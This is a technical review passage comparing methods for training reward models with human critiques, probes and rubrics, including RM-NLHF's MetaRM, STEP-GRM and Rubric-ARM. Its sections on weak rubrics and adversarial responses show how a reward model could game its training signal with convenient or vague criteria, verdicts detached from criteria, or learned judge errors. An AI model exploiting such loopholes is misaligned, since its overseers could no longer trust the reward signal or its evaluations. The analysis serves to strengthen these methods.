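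These figures probably overstate how much R-Align improved the models' reasons. Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the training references and judged the test results, so a model could lower its measured spurious correctness by learning what Gemini tends to treat as decisive, whether or not a person would agree. The HelpSteer3 result is the most informative because its references come from human comments. Having people judge the trained models' rationales would show how much of the improvement is real, but the human check by Lai and colleagues covered only the untrained Qwen3-14B.

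### Extending a small supply of human critiques

Only 36,255 of the 164,062 pairs in RM-NLHF's main training set come with human critiques. The other 78% come from twelve datasets that contain only labels, so RM-NLHF needs another reward for the critiques its model writes about those pairs.

The simplest solution is to reward the model's critiques where a human critique exists for reference, and only its verdicts elsewhere. Wang and colleagues tested this by splitting HelpSteer3 at random into two equal halves and ignoring the human critiques in one of them. This model did worse than one trained only on verdicts in both halves.

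They attribute the failure to conflicting rewards. The table of advantages shows how a conflict could arise. With a bonus of 1, a correct verdict with unmatched reasons has an advantage of −0.16 on a pair with a human critique and +0.58 on a pair without one. The model has no way to distinguish the two kinds of pair, so training pushes the same behaviour in opposite directions. But this doesn't fully explain the result. Because the split was random, the two rules together should act roughly like one smaller bonus, which should help a little rather than do harm. The experiments lasted only 150 training steps and are worth repeating before concluding that mixed rewards always fail.

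RM-NLHF's solution is MetaRM, a second model that learns to predict the reward from the prompt, the two responses and the critique, without seeing a human reference. It has the same architecture as the reward model, except that its last layer outputs a number instead of text. It works as follows:

1. Before the main training, the untrained reward model writes eight evaluations of each HelpSteer3 pair. GPT-5-mini compares them with the human critiques, and MetaRM learns to predict the resulting rewards.
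2. At each training step, the reward model writes new evaluations of pairs with and without human critiques.
3. GPT-5-mini scores the new evaluations that have a human reference, and MetaRM trains on these scores.
4. The updated MetaRM predicts rewards for the evaluations that have no reference.
5. GRPO updates the reward model using both sets of rewards.

The system uses MetaRM's prediction only when the verdict is correct, and only to add a bonus. If the maximum bonus is 1 and MetaRM predicts 1.6, the evaluation receives a reward of 1.6. If MetaRM predicts 0.7, the evaluation still receives 1. A mistaken prediction can therefore eliminate the bonus, but it cannot reduce the reward for a correct verdict below 1.

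In the offline version, MetaRM trains only in the first step and then stays fixed. Its accuracy starts out similar to the online version's but gradually declines, because MetaRM learned from the critiques of an untrained model and the reward model's critiques keep changing. Training also makes any kind of critique that MetaRM overrates more common, so it makes mistakes more often. The online version avoids much of this by learning from current critiques before it scores the others.

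The table shows the average over seven benchmarks when half of HelpSteer3 had human critiques.

| Reward for the half without critiques | Qwen, 7B | Llama, 8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Verdict only | 53.5% | 61.7% |
| Verdict and offline MetaRM | 54.9% | 62.7% |
| Verdict and online MetaRM | 55.5% | 63.6% |
| Online MetaRM alone | 55.8% | 61.4% |

Online updating beat the offline version by less than one point on both models, which is a small difference for single training runs. The offline version's declining accuracy is better evidence for updating, and that decline would probably matter more in longer training. Updating too aggressively, with a higher learning rate and two passes over each batch of new scores, lowered the Qwen model's average to 54.1%.

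Relying on MetaRM's prediction without checking the verdict worked slightly better for Qwen, but it lowered the Llama model's score on RewardBench 2 from 52.0% to 35.6%. Keeping the verdict in the reward seems safer when a learned model scores the reasons.

The online version did about as well with human critiques for only half of the data as a model trained with critiques for all of it. Needing fewer human critiques is useful, but both halves came from the same dataset, HelpSteer3, which Wang and colleagues also used for their accuracy check. They caution that the result may not hold for other kinds of data. In the main training run, MetaRM scored critiques about mathematics, safety and social media posts, for which there were no human references to check its scores against.

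They tried to prepare MetaRM for this by also training it on evaluations from the other datasets, using targets based only on whether the verdict was correct. The average was 0.6332, which they took as evidence that HelpSteer3 alone was the better source, but this is practically the same as the recalculated 0.6344. MetaRM apparently learned little about the quality of critiques on those datasets from labels alone, but training on them didn't do much harm either.

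### What the references cost

People who compare two responses have to form reasons anyway, so writing them down may take less work than it seems. Wang and colleagues argue that annotators need only organise their reasons into separate, evidence-based points, and that asking for reasons makes the labels more reliable. This applies to new datasets, but for the many existing datasets that contain only labels, someone would have to reread every pair to add reasons.

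RationaleRM concludes that language models cannot yet replace human annotators in filling this gap, because even the strongest models recover less than 40% of the human points. But those models worked without help, whereas R-Align gives Gemini 3 Pro the label or the annotators' comments, which makes writing a reference much easier. The low figure is therefore weak evidence against R-Align's references, although a model explaining a known label may invent reasons for it.

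*RationalRewards* (2026) extends the same idea to image generation. To avoid paying for written rationales, its procedure generates them from known preferences, filters them for consistency, and trains a smaller model on those that remain. The resulting 8B reward model used 10 to 20 times less training data than comparable models.

The comparison during training also costs money, because another model must read every critique. Wang and colleagues chose GPT-5-mini, at $2 per million tokens, over Gemini 2.5 Pro, at $15. The cheaper model agreed with the hand labels in 42 of 49 cases, and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed in 45. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the cheaper model's errors can limit the reward model and make its training unstable.

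### Why the gain was small in creative writing

RationaleRM raised rationale consistency on HelpSteer3 from 0.2505 before training to 0.3718, an increase of almost half. On creative writing, where different annotators wrote the references, consistency rose only from 0.2385 to 0.2526. With only 207 pairs, that difference could easily be due to chance. The advantage over verdict-only training is more convincing, because that training lowered consistency to 0.1677, so RationaleRM mainly prevented a decline on creative writing.

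One explanation is that the model learned which faults HelpSteer3's annotators tend to mention, and that these differ from what matters in a story or film review. The form of the references may also have contributed, since the creative-writing references can include strengths, unlike the HelpSteer3 lists. In one example, two responses explain how scientists made people see a new colour by stimulating single cells in the eye. The reference criticises one response for mistaking a device's name for a professor's and praises the other for its clear structure and scientific care. A model trained only to find faults would probably miss both points of praise.

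If this is a substantial part of the problem, a simple remedy would be to keep specific strengths in the training references and remove only the vague ones. This would make it harder to tell useful praise from the one-sided praise that verdict-only training encourages, so the matching model would have to check that each strength also distinguishes the two responses.

### Do human reasons exclude better ones?

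A model rewarded for matching people's reasons gains nothing from identifying a problem they missed. Suppose annotators compare two programs and make four points about the worse one. The reward model first lists a serious security flaw that none of them noticed, then two of their points. Its average precision is (1/2 + 2/3)/4, or 0.292. Without the security flaw, it would be 0.5. RationaleRM thus gives the better evaluation a lower reward, and the loss is greatest when the model lists the flaw first, as its seriousness warrants.

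RM-NLHF is more tolerant in this case, because the F1 score falls from 0.667 to 0.571 but both values earn the bonus. R-Align can also give full credit if the decisive point is among the human points on the list, though its meta-judge might still reject the evaluation if it wrongly judges that the model made up the flaw.

R-Align can lose good reasons at an earlier stage, when Gemini merges the annotators' comments. When annotators disagree, Gemini must favour those who point out objective errors over those who care about tone or style. This rule is sensible for a chemistry question, but for the email it would favour the annotator who counted the words over one who found A too curt. A reward model trained on the merged reference would learn to do the same.

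The available results don't show that imitation has made models worse at finding good reasons. RationaleRM did much better than its verdict-only counterpart on JudgeBench, which uses questions with objectively correct answers, where a model limited to typical human complaints should struggle. The 30B model's accuracy on the mathematics part of RM-Bench fell only from 95.9% to 95.5%. But these models are fairly small and may still have a lot to learn from human comments. Imitation could do more harm to a reward model that was already better than its annotators.

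A more recent method, *EnGRICH* (2026), derives criteria from human critiques that can also be applied to pairs without critiques. A separate model called Meta-Critic uses these criteria to reward critiques and to guide the search for better ones during training. *EnGRICH* reports consistent improvements on seven reward-model benchmarks. A criterion is broader than a single comment, so this approach could in principle reward a reason that no annotator gave. In the programming example, a criterion that code should be safe to run would cover the security flaw that the annotators overlooked.

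## Can each criterion-level judgment be checked on its own?

Whether an email keeps to 80 words doesn't depend on which reasons an annotator wrote down. STEP-GRM's training therefore checks each criterion separately instead of comparing a whole rationale with a reference. Chen and colleagues give each criterion that the reward model writes to a second model, which they call a probe. The reward model gets a higher reward when the two models agree on which response the criterion favours. A second training signal uses reference rubrics to improve the choice of criteria.

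### How the probe works

The training has four stages:

1. A large teacher model, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, writes evaluations of preference pairs from four public datasets. Each contains criteria, criterion verdicts and a final verdict. The researchers keep an evaluation only if its final verdict matches the label, which leaves about 109,000 pairs.
2. The reward model, a Qwen3 model with 4 or 8 billion parameters, learns the format by imitating 20,000 of these evaluations.
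3. The researchers split other teacher evaluations into single criteria. From 10,000 such examples, a separate 4B model learns to say which response a criterion favours, or that the two tie. This model is the probe, and its parameters stay fixed from then on.
4. During GRPO, the reward model writes eight evaluations of each pair. Every criterion goes to the probe in a separate request, together with the prompt and both responses. The probe writes a reason of one or two sentences and then its verdict.

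The probe receives neither the other criteria nor any of the reward model's verdicts, so it can't copy those verdicts. Freezing the probe keeps the two models from adapting to each other during training. With 16 pairs per step, if each evaluation has four criteria, the probe answers 512 requests at each of the 500 steps. The reward model doesn't need the probe after training.

If the rubric has $m$ criteria and the two models give the same verdict on $n$ of them, the criterion reward is the share on which they agree:

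$$R_{\text{crit}} = \frac{n}{m}$$

The total reward is

$$R = 1.0\,R_{\text{out}} + 1.0\,R_{\text{crit}} + 0.2\,R_{\text{fmt}},$$

where $R_{\text{out}}$ is 1 if the final verdict matches the label, and $R_{\text{fmt}}$ rewards output in the required format.

Suppose the probe judges the two emails correctly: A wins on the word limit, the two tie on giving a reason, B wins on warmth, and A wins on refusing clearly. The sound evaluation matches the probe on all four criteria and scores 1 + 1 + 0.2 = 2.2. The echoing evaluation matches it on two and scores 1 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 1.7.

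Of the eight evaluations in the discussion of verdict-only training, four are sound and two are echoing. One makes all four comparisons correctly but picks B because it gives warmth triple weight. The last one favours B on every criterion.

| Evaluation | Reward | Advantage in STEP-GRM | Advantage in verdict-only training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sound, verdict A (four) | 2.2 | +0.79 | +0.58 |
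| Echoing, verdict A (two) | 1.7 | −0.05 | +0.58 |
| Correct comparisons, verdict B | 1.2 | −0.90 | −1.73 |
| B on every criterion, verdict B | 0.45 | −2.16 | −1.73 |

Training no longer makes the echoing evaluations more probable, and it penalises correct comparisons that end in a wrong verdict about half as much as before. But GRPO still gives every token in an evaluation the same advantage, so the accurate word count in the echoing evaluation is penalised as much as the unsupported claim about warmth.

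### Weak rubrics that still earn a high reward

The criterion reward averages over the criteria the model writes, so a model can raise it by choosing convenient ones. All three evaluations below end in A.

| Rubric | Criterion verdicts | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only the word limit and the clear refusal | A, A | 2.2 |
| The echoing evaluation plus four trivial criteria that both emails meet, such as being in English | A four times, then four ties | 1.95 |
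| Only warmth and a friendly closing | B, B | 2.2 |

The first evaluation gets the same score as the sound one, although it omits the only respect in which B is better. The second evaluation's score rises from 1.7 because errors make up a smaller share of its judgments.

In the third, both criteria favour B but the model picks A. It earns the full reward because no term requires the final verdict to follow from the criterion verdicts. The model's instructions describe how to combine the criterion verdicts, but the reward doesn't depend on whether the model follows those instructions.

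A reward model can also get around the check by writing vague criteria. The probe's instructions describe a principle as a standard "that reflects overall quality". To decide which email is "an effective refusal", the probe has to compare the emails as a whole, and its answer will usually match the final verdict. A reward model that wrote only such criteria could repeat its verdict for each one, and the probe would usually agree. The model is instructed to write specific, checkable criteria, but again the reward has no term for this. Tracking how many criteria the model writes during training, and how specific they are, would show whether any of this happens in practice.

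### Rescoring an evaluation with a reference rubric

The second signal is supposed to counter such selection. It comes from SDAR, a method that Lu, Yao and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Self-Distilled Agentic Reinforcement Learning* to train agents using written advice that the agents would not have later.

In STEP-GRM, the reward model first writes an evaluation as usual. The same model then recomputes the probability of every token it wrote, this time with a reference rubric in the prompt. It doesn't write a new evaluation. If $z_t$ is the $t$-th token, $c$ the ordinary prompt and $c^+$ the prompt with the reference rubric, the gap in log-probability is

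$$\Delta_t = \log \pi(z_t \mid c^+, z_{<t}) - \log \pi(z_t \mid c, z_{<t}).$$

A positive gap means that the reference rubric makes the token more probable. The gap determines the token's weight, $g_t = \sigma(5\Delta_t)$, and the signal is a loss averaged over all $T$ tokens:

$$L_{\text{priv}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} g_t\left[\log \pi(z_t \mid c^+, z_{<t}) - \log \pi(z_t \mid c, z_{<t})\right]$$

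Training minimises $L_{\text{GRPO}} + 0.1\,L_{\text{priv}}$. In SDAR, the gradient flows only through the last logarithm, so reducing the loss raises the probability of the tokens the model wrote, in proportion to their weights.

Suppose the model has written three criteria for the emails. It opens a fourth, on warmth, with probability 0.2 and closes the rubric with probability 0.8. With a reference rubric that includes warmth, these probabilities become 0.4 and 0.6. The weight is then 0.97 for opening the criterion and 0.19 for closing the rubric. Whichever token the model samples becomes somewhat more probable. But the two probabilities must add up to 1, so over many samples opening the criterion becomes more likely and closing the rubric less likely.

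A token that the reference makes less probable gets a low weight but no penalty. Lu and colleagues chose this because the drop in probability may come from a bad token, poor advice, or the model's failure to use good advice.

The signal acts only on text that the model produces, so it can't reinforce a warmth criterion if none of the eight evaluations mentions warmth. It can make the model less likely to stop after two convenient criteria, but a rubric with only those two still earns 2.2.

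In the rescoring prompt, the reference also labels each criterion with the response it favours, and the model is told to aggregate these labels. Chen and colleagues describe the signal as mainly shaping the structure of the evaluation, but it can also favour particular criterion verdicts and the final verdict, including wrong ones if the labels are wrong. The prompt calls the criteria "expert-provided", but the paper doesn't identify the experts.

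Results for this technique elsewhere are mixed. Lu and colleagues reported that a 3B model completed 84.4% of household tasks in a text game with the technique, against 75.0% with plain GRPO. *More Methods, Better Agents?* (Zhong, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared ten related methods with GRPO in twelve combinations of task and model size. Only two had a higher average than GRPO, and SDAR was not one of them. These tasks took many steps, so an agent could drift into situations the advice didn't cover. A reward model writes only one evaluation, so the comparison is a reason for caution but not strong evidence against the technique here.

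### What each signal contributes

Chen and colleagues removed the two signals separately. In the table, the first three result columns are for HelpSteer3, where the references come from annotators' comments. The last column is the 4B model's average over RewardBench and RM-Bench.

| Training | Verdict accuracy | Match with human criteria | Criterion accuracy | Benchmark average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
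| Imitation only | 72.75% | 30.18% | 58.62% | 77.6% |
| Verdict-only | 74.93% | 27.43% | 54.28% | 78.3% |
| Without the probe reward | 75.56% | 32.47% | 56.45% | 78.6% |
| Without the reference rubrics | 76.15% | 28.76% | 63.37% | 78.9% |
| Full STEP-GRM | 76.68% | 35.25% | 65.75% | 79.7% |

Each signal mostly improves what it targets. Compared with verdict-only training, the probe reward alone raises criterion accuracy by 9.1 points and the match with human criteria by 1.3 points. The reference rubrics alone raise criterion accuracy by 2.2 points and the match with human criteria by 5.0 points.

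The rise in criterion accuracy is the best evidence for the method, because the test compares the model with people's comments rather than with its own probe. The test isn't fully independent, since Qwen3.5-Plus prepared the references and did the matching, and it is related to the teacher. Accuracy is also still modest, with about a third of the verdicts wrong on criteria that match a human one.

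On the benchmarks, the full method beats verdict-only training by 1.4 points. Most of that comes from RewardBench, where the 4B model scores 85.3% against 83.5%. On RM-Bench it scores 74.0% against 73.2%. The paper reports no error bars. A score of 85% on RewardBench's roughly 3,000 pairs has a standard error of about 0.7 points from sampling alone, and variation between training runs adds further uncertainty. However, every variant with at least one of the two signals did better than verdict-only training.

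Removing the weights $g_t$ but keeping the rest of the second signal gives an average of 79.0%, practically the same as the 78.9% without that signal. This is to be expected because, as Zhong and colleagues note, the gradient of this kind of loss doesn't depend on the rescored probabilities when every token has the same weight. The reference rubric therefore affects training only through the weights.

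The 8B model averages 81.5%, the highest of the reward models compared, but it is weak in mathematics. It scores 73.4% on the mathematics part of RM-Bench, while JudgeLRM, a judge trained to reason and built on the same base model, scores 86.4%. A criterion can require a correct answer, but a model that doesn't work through the problem may be unable to identify which answer is correct. STEP-GRM runs with hidden reasoning turned off, and its output has no place for a solution.

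#### Ties and the choice of probe

Without the option of a tie, the benchmark average falls from 79.7% to 79.4%, a drop too small to distinguish from chance. The email example is a better argument for allowing ties. Both emails give a reason, so a model that must choose has to invent a difference. The probe must choose too, and if both guess at random, the reward model loses credit half the time on a question with no right answer. Criterion accuracy would be a more sensitive measure of this than the benchmarks, but the paper doesn't report it for this variant.

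The choice of probe matters more:

| Probe | Benchmark average |
| --- | --- |
| None | 78.6% |
| 4B, untrained | 78.5% |
| 32B, untrained | 78.9% |
| 4B, trained | 79.7% |
| 8B, trained | 79.7% |

An untrained 4B probe works no better than having no probe, while a trained one does better than an untrained model eight times its size. Further reinforcement learning for the probe didn't help (79.5%). Chen and colleagues conclude that training the probe for the task matters more than its size. That may be right, but the trained probe and the reward model also learned from the same teacher, so they may share conventions, such as how small a difference counts as a tie. This would make the probe's answers easier for the reward model to learn. Comparing each probe's verdicts with human judgments on single criteria would show whether the trained one is more accurate.

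### What the probe may inherit from its teacher

The filter on the teacher's evaluations checks only the final verdict, so it has the same weakness as verdict-only training. If the teacher had written the echoing evaluation of the emails, it would have passed the filter and become four training examples for the probe. One would teach the probe that A has the better reason, and another that A's brevity makes it the warmer email. A probe that learned these judgments would reverse the rewards, giving 2.2 to the echoing evaluation and 1.7 to the sound one.

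Even when the final verdict is hidden from the probe, the probe still sees both responses, so it can form an overall preference and apply it to every criterion. Psychologists call this the halo effect when human raters do it. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of automatic essay scoring, found no credible evidence that language models show a stronger halo effect than trained human raters. It leaves the question open because the measured size of the effect depended heavily on how the ratings were calibrated.

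Random errors in the probe would also distort the reward, though less. If the probe judges 80% of criteria correctly, a reward model that judges every criterion correctly earns 2.0 on average for a correct verdict, while one that has learned to predict the probe's mistakes earns 2.2.

#### Does judging one criterion at a time help?

STEP-GRM's ablations don't include a probe that receives the whole rubric, so they don't measure how much the isolation contributes. Other systems don't use isolation. *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026), for instance, uses an 8B verifier that judges all the criteria in one pass.

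*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) provides the most direct comparison between judging criteria separately and judging them together. Three language models judged the same 5,003 text-criterion pairs twice, once with each criterion in its own request and once with the whole rubric in a single request. The pairs came from nine sets of human-labelled texts, including essays, dialogues and medical answers, which gave 27 comparisons, one for each model on each set. Accuracy was higher with the whole rubric in 13 comparisons, lower in 11 and equal in 3, and most of the differences were small.

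Isolation therefore doesn't generally make a judge more accurate. But these judges scored single texts rather than picking a winner, so their criterion verdicts were less likely to be skewed toward an overall verdict. The study doesn't rule out a benefit in STEP-GRM's setting, where a probe with access to the final verdict could simply repeat it. Judging each criterion in a separate request took 4.9 times as many calls but cost only 1.2 to 1.8 times as much, mainly because the judges wrote something about each criterion either way.

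A more serious problem with using agreement as a reward is that judges can share errors. In the same study, the judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels on all seven sets with graded criteria. Rao and Callison-Burch also examined the most confident errors of Jev, a classifier that outputs probabilities without written reasoning. The language models gave the same wrong answer in 96% of those cases, while independent errors would have coincided in about 50%. If judges with such different designs share mistakes, two Qwen3 models trained on the same teacher probably share more. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) similarly reports that clarifying the wording of rubrics without human labels made language-model judges agree more with each other, but not with people.

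Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the STEP-GRM results so far come only from 4B and 8B Qwen models. Testing a probe from another model family, trained on another teacher's evaluations, would show how well the method generalizes and how much it depends on tendencies the models share.

### Better labels for single criteria

Human labels would address the inheritance problem because they don't depend on a teacher's final verdict, so they can't pass on a teacher's rationalisations. *AdvancedIF* (2025) trains a verifier on experts' judgments of whether a response meets each criterion. The verifier first learns to imitate these judgments. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for the share of criteria on which it agrees with the expert. The drawback is that experts have to judge every criterion.

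Such labels may differ considerably from those a strong model would give. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), three language models judged rubric items that experts had also judged. The models agreed with the experts in 89% to 98% of cases where the experts found an item violated, but in only 22% to 49% of cases where the experts found it satisfied, probably because the models were stricter about partial fulfilment. In a pairwise comparison, a judge this strict might fail both responses and call a tie where people see a clear winner.

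Strong models also disagree with each other about individual criteria, so even a single criterion isn't necessarily easy to judge. *Autorubric* (2026) compared the criterion verdicts of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash on research reports. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was between 0.48 and 0.57, depending on how important the criterion was.

The probe's answer could at least reflect this uncertainty. STEP-GRM treats the probe's verdict as correct even when a tie was almost as probable. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests alternatives that keep the probability. One compares the model's probabilities of answering "Yes" and "No" to a criterion, and another trains a small classifier on the model's internal activations. A reward based on such probabilities would penalize the reward model less for disagreeing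 with the probe on a close case than on a clear one.

### Letting a script decide where it can

Some criteria can be checked without a language model's judgment. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates these from the rest in a system for questions about images. If a criterion has a definite target, such as the time shown on a clock, the reward model only extracts the stated value from the response, and a script compares it with the target. The reward model judges the remaining criteria itself and gives no, partial or full credit.

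They trained the reward model on criterion labels from several frontier models, using the median where those models disagreed. On 1,000 test examples, it judged 71.7% of criteria correctly before training, 94.3% after imitation and 95.0% after reinforcement learning. It judged every criterion correctly in 87.3% of examples, a lower figure because each example has about three criteria and any of them can be misjudged. As in STEP-GRM, "correct" here means agreement with other models.

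Yu and colleagues also tested how well the system resisted misleading responses, which the STEP-GRM experiments did not test. They built 1,000 abnormal responses, including some that never state a final answer and others generated by other models to fool the judge. The table shows the system's accuracy on ordinary responses and how often it gave undeserved credit to each of those two kinds.

| Setting | Accuracy, ordinary responses | Undeserved credit, no final answer | Undeserved credit, adversarial |
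| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Target hidden, script decides | 95.0% | 11.5% | 18.0% |
| Target visible to the reward model | 94.6% | 15.7% | 22.4% |
| No script | 95.3% | 15.1% | 21.2% |

The three settings look equally good on ordinary responses and differ only on abnormal ones, which a policy in training would find and exploit. This supports the idea behind STEP-GRM's probe, that a judge should not receive information it could copy, and suggests that accuracy on ordinary responses is a poor measure of the benefit. STEP-GRM could also adopt the script. Its "Hard Rule" tag already marks criteria such as the word limit, but the probe is a language model and still has to count the words itself.

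### Closing the gaps in the reward

*Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) describes ReVeR, a system that rules out several of STEP-GRM's loopholes. One model writes the rubric from the prompt alone, so it can't tailor the criteria to a favoured response. A judge that can run Python then gives a verdict on each criterion, and a separate function computes the reward from those verdicts. If two criterion verdicts were for B, the function could not return A. ReVeR scores each response separately. Like any system that writes its rubric in advance, it may miss the difference that matters between two responses.

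*EnGRICH* keeps criteria that depend on the responses but penalizes omissions. A language model lists one to five decisive points about a pair, without access to the critique under test. A frozen verifier then reads the critique with its final choice removed and marks each point as matched, missing or incorrect. If the list for the emails included B's greater warmth, an evaluation that covered only the word limit and the clear refusal would lose credit for the missing point, while the echoing evaluation would have it marked incorrect. But if the language model also left warmth off the list, neither evaluation would lose credit.

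## Can a rubric be judged by whether it leads to the correct verdict?

Most preference datasets contain no written reasons, reference rubrics or labels for single criteria. Several research groups therefore score a rubric by its effect on the verdict. A judge compares the two responses with the rubric in view, and the rubric counts as good if the judge picks the preferred response. In the simplest form, a rubric $r$ earns

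$$R(r) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } v(x, r) = l \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $x$ stands for the prompt with both responses, $v(x, r)$ is the judge's verdict when it uses $r$, and $l$ is the label.

Judging a rubric by whether it leads to the correct verdict gives it a reward of its own. If the same judge reliably reaches different verdicts with two rubrics, the difference must come from the rubrics, and training can favour the one that leads to the correct verdict more often. But the reward depends only on the resulting verdict, not on what the criteria say.

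### Filtering rubrics by their verdicts

*OpenRubrics*, by Liu, Xu and colleagues, uses this test to clean a dataset. A language model receives a prompt, two responses and the preference label, and writes a rubric that explains the preference. Like STEP-GRM's, the rubric is divided into hard rules and principles. In one example, a user asks for the negative form of "I was delighted to hear from you". The preferred response negates the delight, while the rejected one, "I did not hear from you", changes what happened. The rubric has a hard rule about using the negative form and a principle about preserving the original meaning.

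The same language model then judges the pair using the rubric, and the researchers keep the rubric only if the verdict matches the label. If a prompt has more than two ranked responses, the rubric must also lead to the right verdict on at least half of the pairs of responses. The collection covers about 35,700 instructions. For the scientific and medical prompts, the labels come from open reward models instead of people, so a rubric passes if it leads to a verdict that agrees with another model's ranking.

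The researchers used this data to fine-tune one Qwen3-8B model to write rubrics from the prompt alone and another to judge with them. The combined system, Rubric-RM, averages 70.1% on ten sets of preference pairs, against 61.7% for the 7B version of RM-R1 and 57.7% for an untrained Qwen3-8B that performs the same two steps. Those gains reflect the combined effect of new data, a trained rubric writer and a trained judge, so they don't show how much the filter contributes.

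*Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) applies a similar filter to generated and edited images. Given two images and which one people preferred, a model writes five candidate rubrics to explain the preference. A verification step checks whether each rubric supports that preference. The model revises any rubric that fails, up to a fixed number of times. A language model then merges the rubrics that pass into one rubric for the whole task.

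This method involves no training. Adding the merged rubric to a judge's instructions raised accuracy by 1.7 to 6.3 points across three judges and four benchmarks. Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy rose from 59.2% to 65.5% on a set of edited images.

The paper fairly calls its verification a "weak safeguard" against self-reinforcing errors. A rubric with no bearing on quality would still lead to the right verdict about half the time. If the model could revise it three times and each attempt were an independent guess, some version would pass with a probability of $1 - 0.5^4$, or 94%. Merging offers some further protection, because a criterion that suits only one pair of images is less likely to end up in a rubric meant for all of them.

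### Training the rubric writer and the judge in turn

A filter can only choose among rubrics that a model already writes. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, use the test as a reward instead, so that the model learns to write different ones. Their system, Rubric-ARM, consists of two Qwen3-8B models, one that writes a rubric from the prompt and one that compares the responses with it. Both first imitate synthetic examples. Training then alternates:

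1. The rubric writer stays fixed and supplies one rubric for each pair. GRPO trains the judge to reach the correct verdict, with an additional reward for addressing every criterion in the required format.
2. The judge stays fixed. The writer samples several rubrics for each prompt, the judge gives one verdict with each, and GRPO reinforces the rubrics that led to the correct verdict.
3. The cycle starts again on a new part of the data.

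Training starts with the judge because an unreliable judge rewards rubrics almost at random. If the judge reaches the correct verdict with probability $p$ under a given rubric, the variance of that rubric's reward is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 for a judge that guesses and 0.09 for one that is right 90% of the time.

Reversing the training order lowered Rubric-ARM's average accuracy from 74.8% to 72.4%. Most of this drop comes from one of the ten test sets, the precise-instruction part of RewardBench 2, where accuracy fell from 41.9% to 24.4%. On the other nine, the average fell from 78.4% to 77.6%. Training the judge first probably helps, but less than the overall average suggests.

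Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *RUBRIC-ARROW*, adapt the scheme to a judge that scores each response separately. Such judges often produce ties, because two responses can satisfy the same number of criteria. RUBRIC-ARROW therefore replaces each yes or no with the difference between the judge's probabilities for the two answers,

$$d_k = p_k^{\text{true}} - p_k^{\text{false}},$$

and averages these differences with fixed weights. If the judge is 90% sure that email A refuses clearly and 60% sure that email B does, the criterion gives A 0.8 and B 0.2, although both count as a yes.

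The probabilities helped on one of the two benchmarks tested. On InfoBench, they gave the correct verdict for 408 of 488 pairs, or 83.6%. Keeping the yes/no scores and breaking ties at random would give about 78.3%. On IFBench, the corresponding figures are 70.9% and 70.4%, and the probabilities resolved 68 of 115 ties correctly, while random numbers resolved 67.

RUBRIC-ARROW trains its judge by having it score each response several times. Each score for the preferred response earns a reward of 1 if it is higher than the rejected response's average, and each score for the rejected response earns 1 if it is lower than the preferred response's average. The rubric writer earns 1 if the preferred response scores higher under its rubric, minus a penalty for long or repetitive rubrics. Removing the penalty lowered the average from 73.1% to 72.3%. The penalty is the only part of the reward that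 depends on the rubric's text, but it measures concision, and an invalid rubric can also be concise.

The table shows average accuracy on the same ten sets of pairs.

| Reward model | How it uses the verdict test | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RM-R1, 7B | No separate test of the rubric | 61.7% |
| RM-R1, 32B | No separate test of the rubric | 74.0% |
| Rubric-RM, 8B | Filter | 70.1% |
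| RUBRIC-ARROW before reinforcement learning, 8B | Filter | 69.3% |
| RUBRIC-ARROW, 8B | Filter, then reward | 73.1% |
| Rubric-ARM, 8B | Filter, then reward | 74.8% |

Reinforcement learning added 3.8 points to RUBRIC-ARROW, and Rubric-ARM is 4.7 points ahead of Rubric-RM. In both systems the judge improved along with the rubric writer, so these averages don't measure how much the rubrics improved. Giving an unrelated judge the rubrics from before and after training would help separate the two improvements.

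### Teaching the judge to reject a rubric

C2, the system by Kawabata and Sugawara, also prepares the judge for bad rubrics, which their earlier experiments had shown can make it less accurate than no rubric at all. It starts by measuring how each rubric shifts an untrained judge. If $\bar{l}$ is the wrong verdict, the margin without a rubric is

$$m_\varnothing = \log p(l \mid x) - \log p(\bar{l} \mid x),$$

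and $m(r)$ is the same quantity with rubric $r$. A positive margin means that the judge favours the correct response. C2 classifies a rubric as

- helpful if $m(r) > \max(0, m_\varnothing)$
- misleading if $m(r) < \min(0, m_\varnothing)$

and leaves all others unused.

Suppose the judge slightly favours the wrong email, with a margin of −0.4. The next table converts the margins into probabilities, assuming the judge answers only A or B.

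| Rubric | Margin | Probability of the correct verdict | Classification |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | −0.4 | 40% | – |
| First | +0.7 | 67% | Helpful |
| Second | −1.1 | 25% | Misleading |
| Third | −0.2 | 45% | Neither |

The third rubric moves the judge in the right direction, but the judge still favours the wrong email. If the judge had started with a margin of +0.4, a rubric that lowered it to +0.2 would also count as neither, because the verdict would remain correct.

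For each pair, the untrained model writes 16 rubrics, and C2 keeps the helpful one with the highest margin and the misleading one with the lowest. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) then trains the rubric writer on these two, making the helpful rubric more probable relative to the misleading one. GRPO trains the judge on pairs with and without rubrics. When given a rubric, the judge must first label it helpful or misleading, and it receives a reward for labeling correctly as well as the rewards for format and verdict. In use, the judge discards any rubric it labels misleading and compares the responses again without one.

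The results below are averages over four benchmarks and three training runs.

| Judge | Tulu3-8B-SFT | Qwen3-8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained | 45.3% | 75.0% |
| Trained on verdicts, no rubric | 55.0% | 74.7% |
| The same, with rubrics from the untrained 8B model | 52.8% | 75.6% |
| C2 | 58.3% | 78.5% |
| Trained on verdicts, with rubrics from Qwen3-32B | 70.4% | 78.4% |

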